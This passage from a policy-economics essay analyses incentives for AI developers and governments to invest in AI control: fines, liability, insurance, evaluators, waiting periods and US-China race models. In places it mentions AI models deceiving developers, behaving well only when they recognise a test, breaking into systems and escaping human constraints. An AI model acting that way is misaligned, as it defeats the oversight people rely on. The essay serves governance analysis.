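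Disclosure helps most with developers' ignorance about their rivals, but less than one might expect. Competitors can read each other's published frameworks, but incident reports in California go to the state's emergency office, which keeps them confidential and publishes only anonymous summaries. The definition of a critical incident is also narrow. It covers a loss of control that kills or injures somebody, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer, so a break-in like the one Google kept quiet about for four months may not count. However, developers must also send the office regular summaries of any catastrophic risk they see in their internal use of AI, which competitors can't observe and where loss of control could well begin.

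### How large the fines are

A breach of SB 53 can cost a developer up to $1 million. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Judging by figures reported from its prospectus, Anthropic had revenue of roughly $20 billion in the first half of 2026, or $1 million about every 13 minutes. One million dollars is also less than 0.3% of what the company seems to have spent on safety research in those six months. A fine of that size can make a company file its reports on time, because filing costs little, but it can't make a company accept a delay.

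The maximum European fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at that level for a year, 3% would be about $1.2 billion, more than the estimated cost of its safety research over the same year. Losing European customers could hurt more than the fine. But a company also considers how likely it is to be caught. If it thought the chance was one in ten, a $1.2 billion penalty would deter it only from breaches worth less than $120 million.

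US states might also lose the power to set stricter rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposal for federal legislation because it describes how state law would be replaced in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors the new system would rely on. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic holds that Congress should override state rules only with rules that are at least as strict.

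Amodei's outline of 30 November would go beyond all these laws. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists its main points, including safety thresholds that a company would have to meet before making its models more capable, and official power to block an unsafe model. Such a threshold would create a true duty to invest in control, because a developer that neglected it would have to stop making its models more capable. Developers would also need control research to compete, as they needed RLHF for chatbots. But someone would have to set the threshold, and there is still no way to measure how much capability existing methods can control.

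### Liability and insurance

Courts can directly address a developer's neglect of harm to others by making it pay for the damage it causes. In the first example, a disaster would cost society 1,000. If the developer expected to pay all of that, cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth 10 to it. That exceeds the full cost of 7, which includes the lower chance of winning the prize. Liability can therefore give the developer enough reason to reduce the risk even if the prize stays the same, and no regulator has to decide which precautions are worthwhile.

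A company can't pay more than it owns. A developer with assets of 300 would lose at most 300, so the measure would be worth only 3 to it and it would decline. It would need assets of at least 700 to justify the cost. With that much to lose, it has enough incentive to take the measure even if victims don't recover everything. A developer with less leaves other people to bear part of the risk it takes, and economists call such a company judgment-proof. Liability fails completely for the worst disasters, because there might be nobody left to sue or no court to hear the case.

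Amodei wants developers to pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and Mowshowitz quotes him as adding that compliance with a safety law should not protect them from liability. Under that standard, a company that has taken reasonable care pays nothing for any harm it still causes. Courts often consider industry practice when they decide what is reasonable, so if every developer rushes its testing, rushed testing may seem reasonable. Under strict liability, a developer would pay regardless of fault, which would give it a reason to look for precautions its rivals had not thought of. But it would also pay for harm it could not have prevented, which might discourage useful products.

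Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has suggested that courts could get around the limit on assets by adding a penalty to small accidents for the larger ones the same conduct could have caused. Suppose careless conduct creates a 1% chance of a contained accident and a 0.01% chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion more damage than the company can pay for. The expected unpaid damage is $100 million. A $10 billion penalty after a contained accident would raise the company's expected payment by the same amount, so the company would have to take the disaster into account in advance. The break-in at Hugging Face might have justified such a penalty, but the judge or jury would have had to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that had never happened, and experts' estimates of that chance differ enormously. The method also misses any disaster that comes without a smaller accident first.

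Compulsory insurance is another answer. If a developer had to buy cover for the full 1,000, its premium would fall by about 10 when it reduced the risk by one percentage point, so it would adopt the measure even if it owned very little. The insurer would also want to inspect the company, much as the insurance of American nuclear plants depends partly on INPO's grades. But the insurer must be able to pay for the disaster and tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. Insurers usually learn the risk from past claims and spread it over many customers who don't all have accidents at once. There are no past AI catastrophes to learn from, and a single failure in a popular model could hit thousands of policyholders on the same day. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large American insurers had sought permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

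Insurance could still cover moderate-sized accidents, and the government could back a common fund, as it does for nuclear power. Developers would then have a financial interest in one another's precautions, as American nuclear operators do.

ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna called for both civil and criminal liability. The threat of prison deters executives even if their company has few assets, but prosecutors must usually prove a guilty state of mind. Representative Ted Lieu asked Amodei whether he would certify that Anthropic could turn off its models and agents, now and in future. If the law required such a certificate, it would be easier to prosecute an executive for knowingly signing a false one than for rushing a training run.

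### Making safety cheaper or computing dearer

Governments could instead change the prices developers face and leave them free to make their own choices. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager examine this approach in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety, and better performance makes a system harder to keep safe.

More expensive computing power could make AI safer by leading developers to build weaker systems, but it would also leave them with less computing power for safety. Jensen and his co-authors find that, among identical competitors, a higher price improves safety only if the production of performance scales faster than the production of safety.

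A simplified example with invented numbers shows the two effects. Suppose a price rise makes every developer use 20% less computing power, divided between safety and performance work as before, and performance falls by 20%. The cut in safety work lowers safety by about 11%. If performance has a weak effect on safety (θ = 0.3 in the notation used earlier), the lower performance makes the system 7% easier to make safe, and safety falls by 4% overall. If the effect is strong (θ = 0.8), the system is 20% easier to make safe, and safety rises by 7% overall. A government that taxed chips without knowing how strong this effect is might increase the danger.

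A subsidy for safety avoids this problem as long as developers can't use the money for anything else. In the first example, a payment of slightly more than 6.5 would persuade the developer to adopt the measure, and society would still come out ahead. Without the prize, 1.5 would be enough, so the prize more than quadruples the public cost of the same precaution. A subsidy also requires distinguishing safety research from capability research, a distinction Gan found important, and it would give developers more reason to blur the two.

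Jensen and his co-authors also ask which developer a government should support with cheaper computing. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wishes, presumably because that developer gets far enough ahead to be careful without being overtaken. Supporting a developer usually helps if it fears disaster much more than the others do, but often makes things worse if it is only somewhat more careful.

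One possible explanation is that a modest subsidy brings the careful developer closer to the leader, who then cuts precautions to stay in front, as in the race that Armstrong and his colleagues describe. A developer that asks for public support because it is more responsible than its competitors would have to be much more responsible for the support to help, and outsiders would have to be able to tell.

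### Evaluators inside companies

Anthropic has promised outside evaluators a desk, a badge, a company laptop and the right to publish what they find without its approval. Holland & Knight point out that a company can adopt this measure without coordinating with competitors, so it raises no competition-law problem. Amodei compares the evaluators to the government officials who work inside large banks, but Anthropic chooses and hires its evaluators and could decline to renew their contracts.

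Anthropic's June proposal for legislation would set up a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one, The Decoder reports. The voluntary arrangements have no such system.

Evaluators mainly help developers learn what their rivals are doing. They could confirm that a company had stopped a training run or kept its promised waiting period, and a competitor could respond within days instead of waiting for the next release. To do this, evaluators need permission to publish quickly and in enough detail, and secrecy about training methods makes both harder. Fudenberg and Koh's result about monitoring is another reason to want fast and reliable reports, because a partial improvement in monitoring can backfire between firms that deeply distrust each other. Evaluators don't change what a company gains by being first or make it pay for harm to others.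 A developer that didn't want to hold back could admit evaluators, let them publish that it was racing, and continue.

### A standards body

Hassabis proposed in July that the United States create a standards body for frontier AI. According to Infobae, the AI industry would finance it under federal supervision, as stockbrokers finance the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees them. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Developers would hand over each frontier model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous knowledge of hacking and biology, weak safeguards and signs of deception. The body would renew the tests every quarter. Participation would be voluntary at first, but later a developer would have to pass the tests to sell a model in the United States.

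Once the tests were compulsory, a developer that neglected control would lose access to its main market, so it would have to give more weight to harm to others. Every developer would face the same tests, which the accord's separate auditors cannot offer, and would know that its rivals had to meet the same standard. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if it thought one necessary. A federally supervised slowdown would carry much less legal risk than a private pact, at least if Congress gave the body that power, and it would reduce the reward for speed because nobody could gain by defying it.

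The proposal is weakest on models that a company has not released. A test in the last month before release comes after the model may have spent weeks writing code and running experiments inside the company. Thirty days is also a short time to detect a system that behaves well when it recognises a test. A body that depends on the industry for money and expertise could come to share the industry's haste, as happened when the aviation regulator delegated much of its work on the 737 MAX to Boeing.

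### A legal waiting period

Amodei's proposed speed limit would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model internally to help build a more capable successor, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

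Of the three proposals, this one most directly affects the reward for being ahead. AI that speeds up research gives the leader a growing advantage, since the leader can use each model to build the next one sooner. A compulsory wait delays that advantage for everyone, so a developer that obeys it does not fall behind others subject to the same law. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait lacks this protection because it does not bind competitors.

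Like Anthropic's own rule, the legal wait would slow development by less than its length. A 90-day wait would delay a developer by 15 days if the new model made research 20% faster, and by 45 days if it doubled the speed. The delay grows as AI takes over more of the research, which is when people most need time to study each model. But developers could spend all 90 days on capability research with the older model, so a waiting period would have to come with a duty to test or to invest.

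Enforcement would be difficult. According to Freedom Bunker, Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, so an inspector would have to check which version wrote each part and whether the work was exempt as safety research. A developer could also train one model continuously and deny that it had finished a new one. Embedded evaluators could catch some of this, and Amodei proposes both measures together.

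Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders consider a speed limit inadequate and want to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. If the United States enforced that law, American companies couldn't build such a system at home, so they would have much less reason to race for it. The country would also give up whatever benefits the system could bring if people learned to control it.

American rules have limited power over developers abroad. A standards body could influence those that want to sell in the United States, because it would control access to that market. A waiting period would not apply to a Chinese developer that sold nothing there, and that developer could immediately use each new model to help build the next.

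## The United States and China

No court can impose a waiting period on both the United States and China. How much Chinese developers invest in keeping AI controllable therefore depends largely on what the Chinese government requires of them. What the US government requires of American developers depends in turn on what it expects China to do.

### How a government's incentives differ from a company's

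A government counts more of the damage than a company does. In the first example, the safety measure costs 2 and is worth only 0.5 to the developer. If 400 of society's total loss of 1,000 would fall on Americans, the measure is worth 4 to the US government, even if it ignores harm to people abroad, so the government has reason to require it. Competition between American companies hardly changes this, because the country loses little when one of them overtakes another. But if the delay helps a Chinese company win the prize, the country loses the same expected 5 that the developer did. The measure then costs the country 7, more than the 4 it is worth, so the government won't require it.

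Governments also care about relative power, because a stronger rival might use its strength against them. This concern can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game described by Abraham and colleagues, each country gets 60 if both hold back, while a country that races alone gets 50 and leaves its rival with 10. If each government counts half of its rival's payoff as a loss to itself, mutual restraint is worth 60 − 30 = 30 and racing alone is worth 50 − 5 = 45. Racing is also the better response to a rival that races. The prospect of a disaster deters each government less because its rival would suffer too, but this doesn't apply if the disaster would kill everyone.

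The remedy for a prisoner's dilemma is to penalize those who don't cooperate. The US government can fine a company such as Google, but no one has the power to fine the US government itself. An agreement between the United States and China must therefore depend on what each country can see the other doing and how it can respond.

### Why both governments should want control

An AI system that escapes human control endangers its owner first, because it runs in the owner's data centres, holds the owner's passwords and may direct the owner's weapons. Generals do not want drones that ignore orders. The Chinese Communist Party has a particular reason to fear losing control of AI, since it tolerates no rival source of power at home and such a system might become one. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping as saying in Washington in September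 that AI development must always be "under human control". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that both countries have a vital interest in avoiding a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

The argument is strongest for failures that a country can survive. A government that loses control of a military system for a day suffers most of the damage itself, so it has a strong reason to prevent another failure. But a permanent loss of control would hurt other countries just as badly, so a government that considers only its own citizens would again invest too little.

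A government may also doubt the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because nobody has experienced it. President Trump told reporters in Ireland on 13 September that "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

A government may also believe in the danger but fear its rival's victory more. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang, recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind. Such a choice is plausible. Suppose a government considers its rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster, and racing would cut the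 chance of that victory from 75% to 50%. The government would then race even if doing so raised the chance of disaster by up to about ten percentage points.

Better control methods would also make a rival's AI more usable. A commander who can't trust a swarm of drones won't fly it. If American researchers published a method that made such swarms reliable, the Chinese military could use it too. The United States had a similar worry about sharing locks for nuclear weapons. Governments may therefore fund control research but keep the results secret, which protects each country from its own AI systems but not from those of other countries.

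### What the models of rival states assume

Most models of races between states assume a trade-off between safety and performance. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models states competing for a technology that would make the winner more secure but could also cause a disaster. In this model, a state can improve its chance of winning by taking less care. The model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager has the same trade-off, but the danger also depends on what states know about each other.

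Both models assume that taking precautions puts a state at a disadvantage. To the extent that a controllable system is also a better weapon, states will take precautions anyway. The models fit best when commanders see no benefit in a precaution, such as giving researchers three months to check whether a system is hiding its intentions.

Abraham and colleagues also extend their two-country game over many rounds. AGI arrives in each round with a fixed probability, and until it does, each government can see what the other did and respond. Suppose both promise to hold back, and to race forever after if either breaks the promise. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint is worth 60, racing alone 70 and mutual racing 50. If we ignore any profits before AGI arrives, a government that cheats gets 70 when AGI arrives in that round and 50 otherwise, because the other side retaliates. Cheating therefore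 beats the 60 from mutual restraint only if the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is above one half.

A round here is the time it takes to detect cheating. If inspectors need a month, restraint can last until AGI is more likely than not to arrive within a month, but if they need two years, it fails much earlier. Restraint depends on detection because a government can't retaliate against cheating it never discovers. Restraint is also easier to sustain if careful development earns more than hurried development before AGI arrives, perhaps because armies and businesses prefer systems that obey.

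### Launching at an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the financial economist David Tan, examines the last step of the race, when a state decides whether to launch an AGI that may not be safe. Suppose the system would be worth 100 if safe, has an 80% chance of being safe and costs 10 to launch. If it isn't safe, both countries suffer the disaster. A state that launches can expect a benefit of 80, minus the cost of 10 and a fifth of the loss from a disaster. If its rival launches an equally risky system instead, the state has the same expected loss from a disaster and no benefit.

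| Loss to each country in a disaster | It launches first | Its rival launches first | Nobody launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −30 | −100 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 0 |

In both rows, launching first is 70 better than letting the rival launch first, because the expected damage from a disaster appears in both columns and cancels out. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values at which states launch despite an expected loss. This range widens as the disaster gets worse. In this example, it runs from 12.5 to 137.5 if a disaster does 500 in damage, and from 12.5 to 262.5 if it does 1,000.

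The last column, which Tan's comparison leaves out, shows that this result depends on his assumption that the race is under way and somebody will launch. If a government is instead unsure what its rival will do, and a disaster would cost 500, waiting has an expected cost of 100 multiplied by the chance that the rival launches. The government should then launch only if it puts that chance above 30%. If a disaster would cost 1,000, the threshold rises to 65%. A worse disaster therefore does deter governments, unless they are already certain that their rivals will launch. Tan contrasts AI with a nuclear stand-off, in which a side that holds its fire can expect to survive.

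Confidence in one's own caution makes the problem worse. If a government believes that its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, the advantage of launching first rises from 70 to 120. If the loss from a disaster is 1,000, the advantage is 170. The governments that most fear a disaster then have the strongest reason to launch first if they also think they are more careful than their rivals, and both governments can think this at once.

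Two of Tan's remedies are hard to apply to states. The first would make anyone who launches an uncertified system forfeit a large deposit, but someone has to hold the deposit and judge the certificate. The second would have the winner share its gains with the loser. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 48% of the gains for the states to wait as long as is best for them jointly, and the loser would have to trust a newly dominant power to pay.

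His analysis of inspections is more useful. While both sides are far from finishing, a government that learns from inspections that its rival is years away can take more care. When one side is close to finishing, the same information may lead the side that is behind to launch a worse system first. In the many-round version of the RAND game, there is also no time to punish cheating once advanced AI is about to arrive. Both models suggest that governments should agree on terms early.

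### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a penalty for racing that no higher authority has to enforce. They expect that if a state saw a rival close to a monopoly on superintelligence, it would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks on training runs and in the extreme with missile strikes on data centres. They argue that if each side knows this, neither gains by racing. They call the stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the superpowers' position. To make it more stable, they suggest that governments make clear which acts would escalate a conflict and build data centres away from cities.

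In the prisoner's dilemma above, a state facing a restrained rival gets a payoff 10 higher from racing than from restraint. If successful sabotage would lower the racing state's payoff by 40, the threat deters it from racing once the chance of success is above 25%. The chance would have to be above 50% to make restraint the better choice even against a rival that races.

It is doubtful that sabotage could reach such odds. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear whether cyberattacks would stop a project, and hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They add that a government might still take the risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself, as the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. The scheme's worst feature is that the threat is least believable early on, when it could prevent a race, and most believable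 in a crisis.

The two sides would also need to recognise the same threshold. Inspectors can count missiles, but estimates of AI capability are imprecise, so the two governments may disagree about whether a training run is ordinary or a bid for dominance. Better algorithms may eventually let developers reach dangerous capabilities with widely available chips, leaving no obvious target.

The proposal has another drawback for investment in control, because sabotage punishes developers for moving fast without rewarding them for being careful. A government that expects an attack will want to hide and disperse its projects, which makes it harder to admit outside evaluators. It will also spend on protecting data centres before it spends on understanding the models inside them. An attack that damaged a developer's monitoring could cause the loss of control that the proposal is meant to prevent.

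### Is China racing?

All these models assume that both states want to win the race. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China does. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race and no clear public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They quote the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" created and promoted almost all of the race narrative, and they note that technology companies do much of the lobbying.

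A government would have reason to conceal such a race, so public silence is limited evidence that there isn't one. China's developers compete to sell good models, but that isn't the same as a national decision to neglect precautions. The distinction matters because a mistaken belief that the other side is racing can start a real race. In the assurance game described earlier, each side should hold back only if it puts the chance of the other's restraint above two in three. If Washington wrongly puts that chance at one in three, it will race, and Beijing will then have good reason to race too.

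### Trump's and Bessent's case for staying ahead

President Trump answered the calls for a slowdown in September by saying that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, because "whoever wins AI wins". He also said that winning would help address the risks, as Superville and Tang report. More specifically, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that American developers' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using to break into computers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

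Bessent's argument is plausible for that danger, since a defender with better AI can find and fix flaws before an attacker uses them. It doesn't apply to an American system that its own developer can't control.

Trump's argument could apply to loss of control if the leading country used its lead to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to do extra work on alignment. The leader does this in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors. But a president who rejects any slowdown is refusing to use the lead this way. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan relies on China not starting a preventive war while it falls behind. They also say the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligent system would be aligned.

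### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two governments nevertheless began to talk. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that they would hold a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, which cites Reuters, trade negotiators on both sides then did most of the coordinating. It helps that they meet often and know each other, but they are also bargaining over chips and tariffs. A negotiator who knows the other side wants a safety agreement has a reason to demand a concession in return, even if his own side wants the agreement too.

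Asia Times (2026) describes suspicion among Chinese commentators and state media, who argued in July that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead. They also predicted the tighter controls on Chinese AI that followed.

At their Washington summit in late September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, starting by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody said which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel could still be valuable. If AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might take it for an attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But Beijing would have to believe that a developer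 can lose control of its agents, which is easier to believe after the summer's break-ins.

Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe. But she said they have also stressed AI's value for global competition, which makes strong joint action very difficult.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against the safety risks of AI and said it must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two men had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and neither country should launch a major operation without a person involved.

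VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding. By contrast, the White House published a narrower commitment from November 2024, in which President Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's description is the only account of the newer understanding, and it leaves unclear what counts as a major operation and whether a person who approves a machine's plan in ten seconds is "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

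Even a precise version would cover only part of the problem, because it concerns how armies use AI and not how developers build it. A company could lose control of a model during training without any military officer having made a decision.

On 20 November Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. In Shenzhen the same week, he had promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation". Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that at the press conference he repeated that "whoever wins SI wins", using his preferred term, super intelligence. The newspaper quotes Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, who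 thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, and Bessent had said much the same.

This position is consistent, because rivals can share warnings and still compete. But it leaves the reward for speed unchanged, and in most of the models that reward puts those who show restraint at a disadvantage.

### Rules about chips

The firmest American rule of the autumn was about access to chips. The Commerce Department released it on 16 November, and the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains it. American rules already restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give companies based in China more than a set amount of computing power.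 The rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later takes on such customers. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies.

The US rule on remote access to AI chips abroad has a threshold of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). American developers were already building clusters of 100,000 such chips in 2024, so the threshold is less than a hundredth of that size. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

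If the chip rule works, it slows Chinese developers and lengthens the American lead, but that may not improve control. By the formula of Armstrong and his co-authors, if the rule doubled both the lead and the hostility between the sides, the leader could take no more safety precautions than before. The longer lead helps only if it grows faster than the hostility and the leader uses it for safety.

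The lead may not last either. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200 chips, the best they can buy with a licence, because they were trying to develop their own, though he thought they were many years behind. Trump conceded that China would make chips if America didn't sell them. If China had its own supply, it would be harder to slow down, and American officials would know less about how much computing power it had. For now, the rule may help future inspectors a little, because exporters have to collect records of who uses the chips in foreign data centres. A treaty limiting training runs would need the same kind of record for both countries.

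### What China requires and what it plans

China has had binding rules for chatbots since August 2023. Companies must register their algorithms and pass a security assessment before they offer generative AI to the public. The United States has no such requirement. The assessment screens closely for forbidden political content, but a model that avoids such content may still deceive its engineers. The rules also exempt systems that a company develops and uses only internally.

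On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Such standards could close the gap for internal use, depending on what they require. We can't tell from the announcement whether a developer would ever have to stop training.

The same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

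The Qiushi essay is good evidence that some people in Beijing take the danger seriously, because Party officials read the journal to learn which views the leadership approves. It is weaker evidence of what China will give up, because the essay is about global governance, which China wants to lead, and a warning about frontier models applies mostly to the American companies that build the most capable ones. The planned standards will be a better test of that, especially if Chinese developers complain about them.

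### What governments spend

Britain is a useful comparison because it has little prospect of leading the AI race. Its government gave a new AI taskforce £100 million in 2023. The AI Security Institute that grew out of it has had a budget of about £66 million ($88 million) a year, and in 2025 it started a £15 million fund for alignment research by outsiders. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American equivalent, which is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is part of the government's standards agency. China's counterpart, founded in 2025, is a network of existing universities and research institutes. It has no comparable published budget, and its members presumably cover much of its cost from their own budgets.

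| Government | Words in 2026 | Binding rules most relevant to control | Public money for research and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Joint guardrails", but no slowdown | No general federal safety duties; limits on China's access to chips | Up to $10 million for its testing centre in 2024 |
| China | AI must stay under human control | Security assessment before public release; wider standards planned | No comparable figure |
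| Britain | Continued support for testing | None that lets its institute block a release | About £66 million a year |

The figures are incomplete because American science and defence agencies also pay for research on reliable AI, and their budgets rarely list it separately. Rendall and colleagues note, however, that an early 2025 drive to dismiss recently hired federal staff affected most of the government's AI specialists, including those working on safety.

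Even so, governments spend little compared with companies. By the rough estimate given earlier, Anthropic used about $360 million of computing power for safety research in the first half of 2026. That is about four times what the British institute has for a year and 36 times the American centre's allowance. Governments therefore depend on developers for most control research and for access to the models they test.

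The amounts are also small compared with the possible damage. If a disaster would cost a country $1 trillion, a programme as large as the British institute pays for itself by lowering the chance of that disaster by one in 11,000. A government that considered only its own taxpayers could justify spending far more than any of the three is known to spend.

Fear of a rival can't explain this shortfall. A training pause might let China catch up, but a grant for monitoring research causes almost no delay, since it takes only a few researchers and chips from other work. A government in a prisoner's dilemma would refuse to slow down but would still spend heavily on making fast development safer. Low spending suggests that officials doubt the danger, expect companies to deal with it, or would like other countries to pay for research that everyone can use.

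Rendall and colleagues think that joint safety research might succeed even if limits on AI development fail. Such research would raise the chance that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to align it, and neither government would have to give up its lead. The United States and China would each have to accept that the other's military might use more AI if that AI were more controllable.
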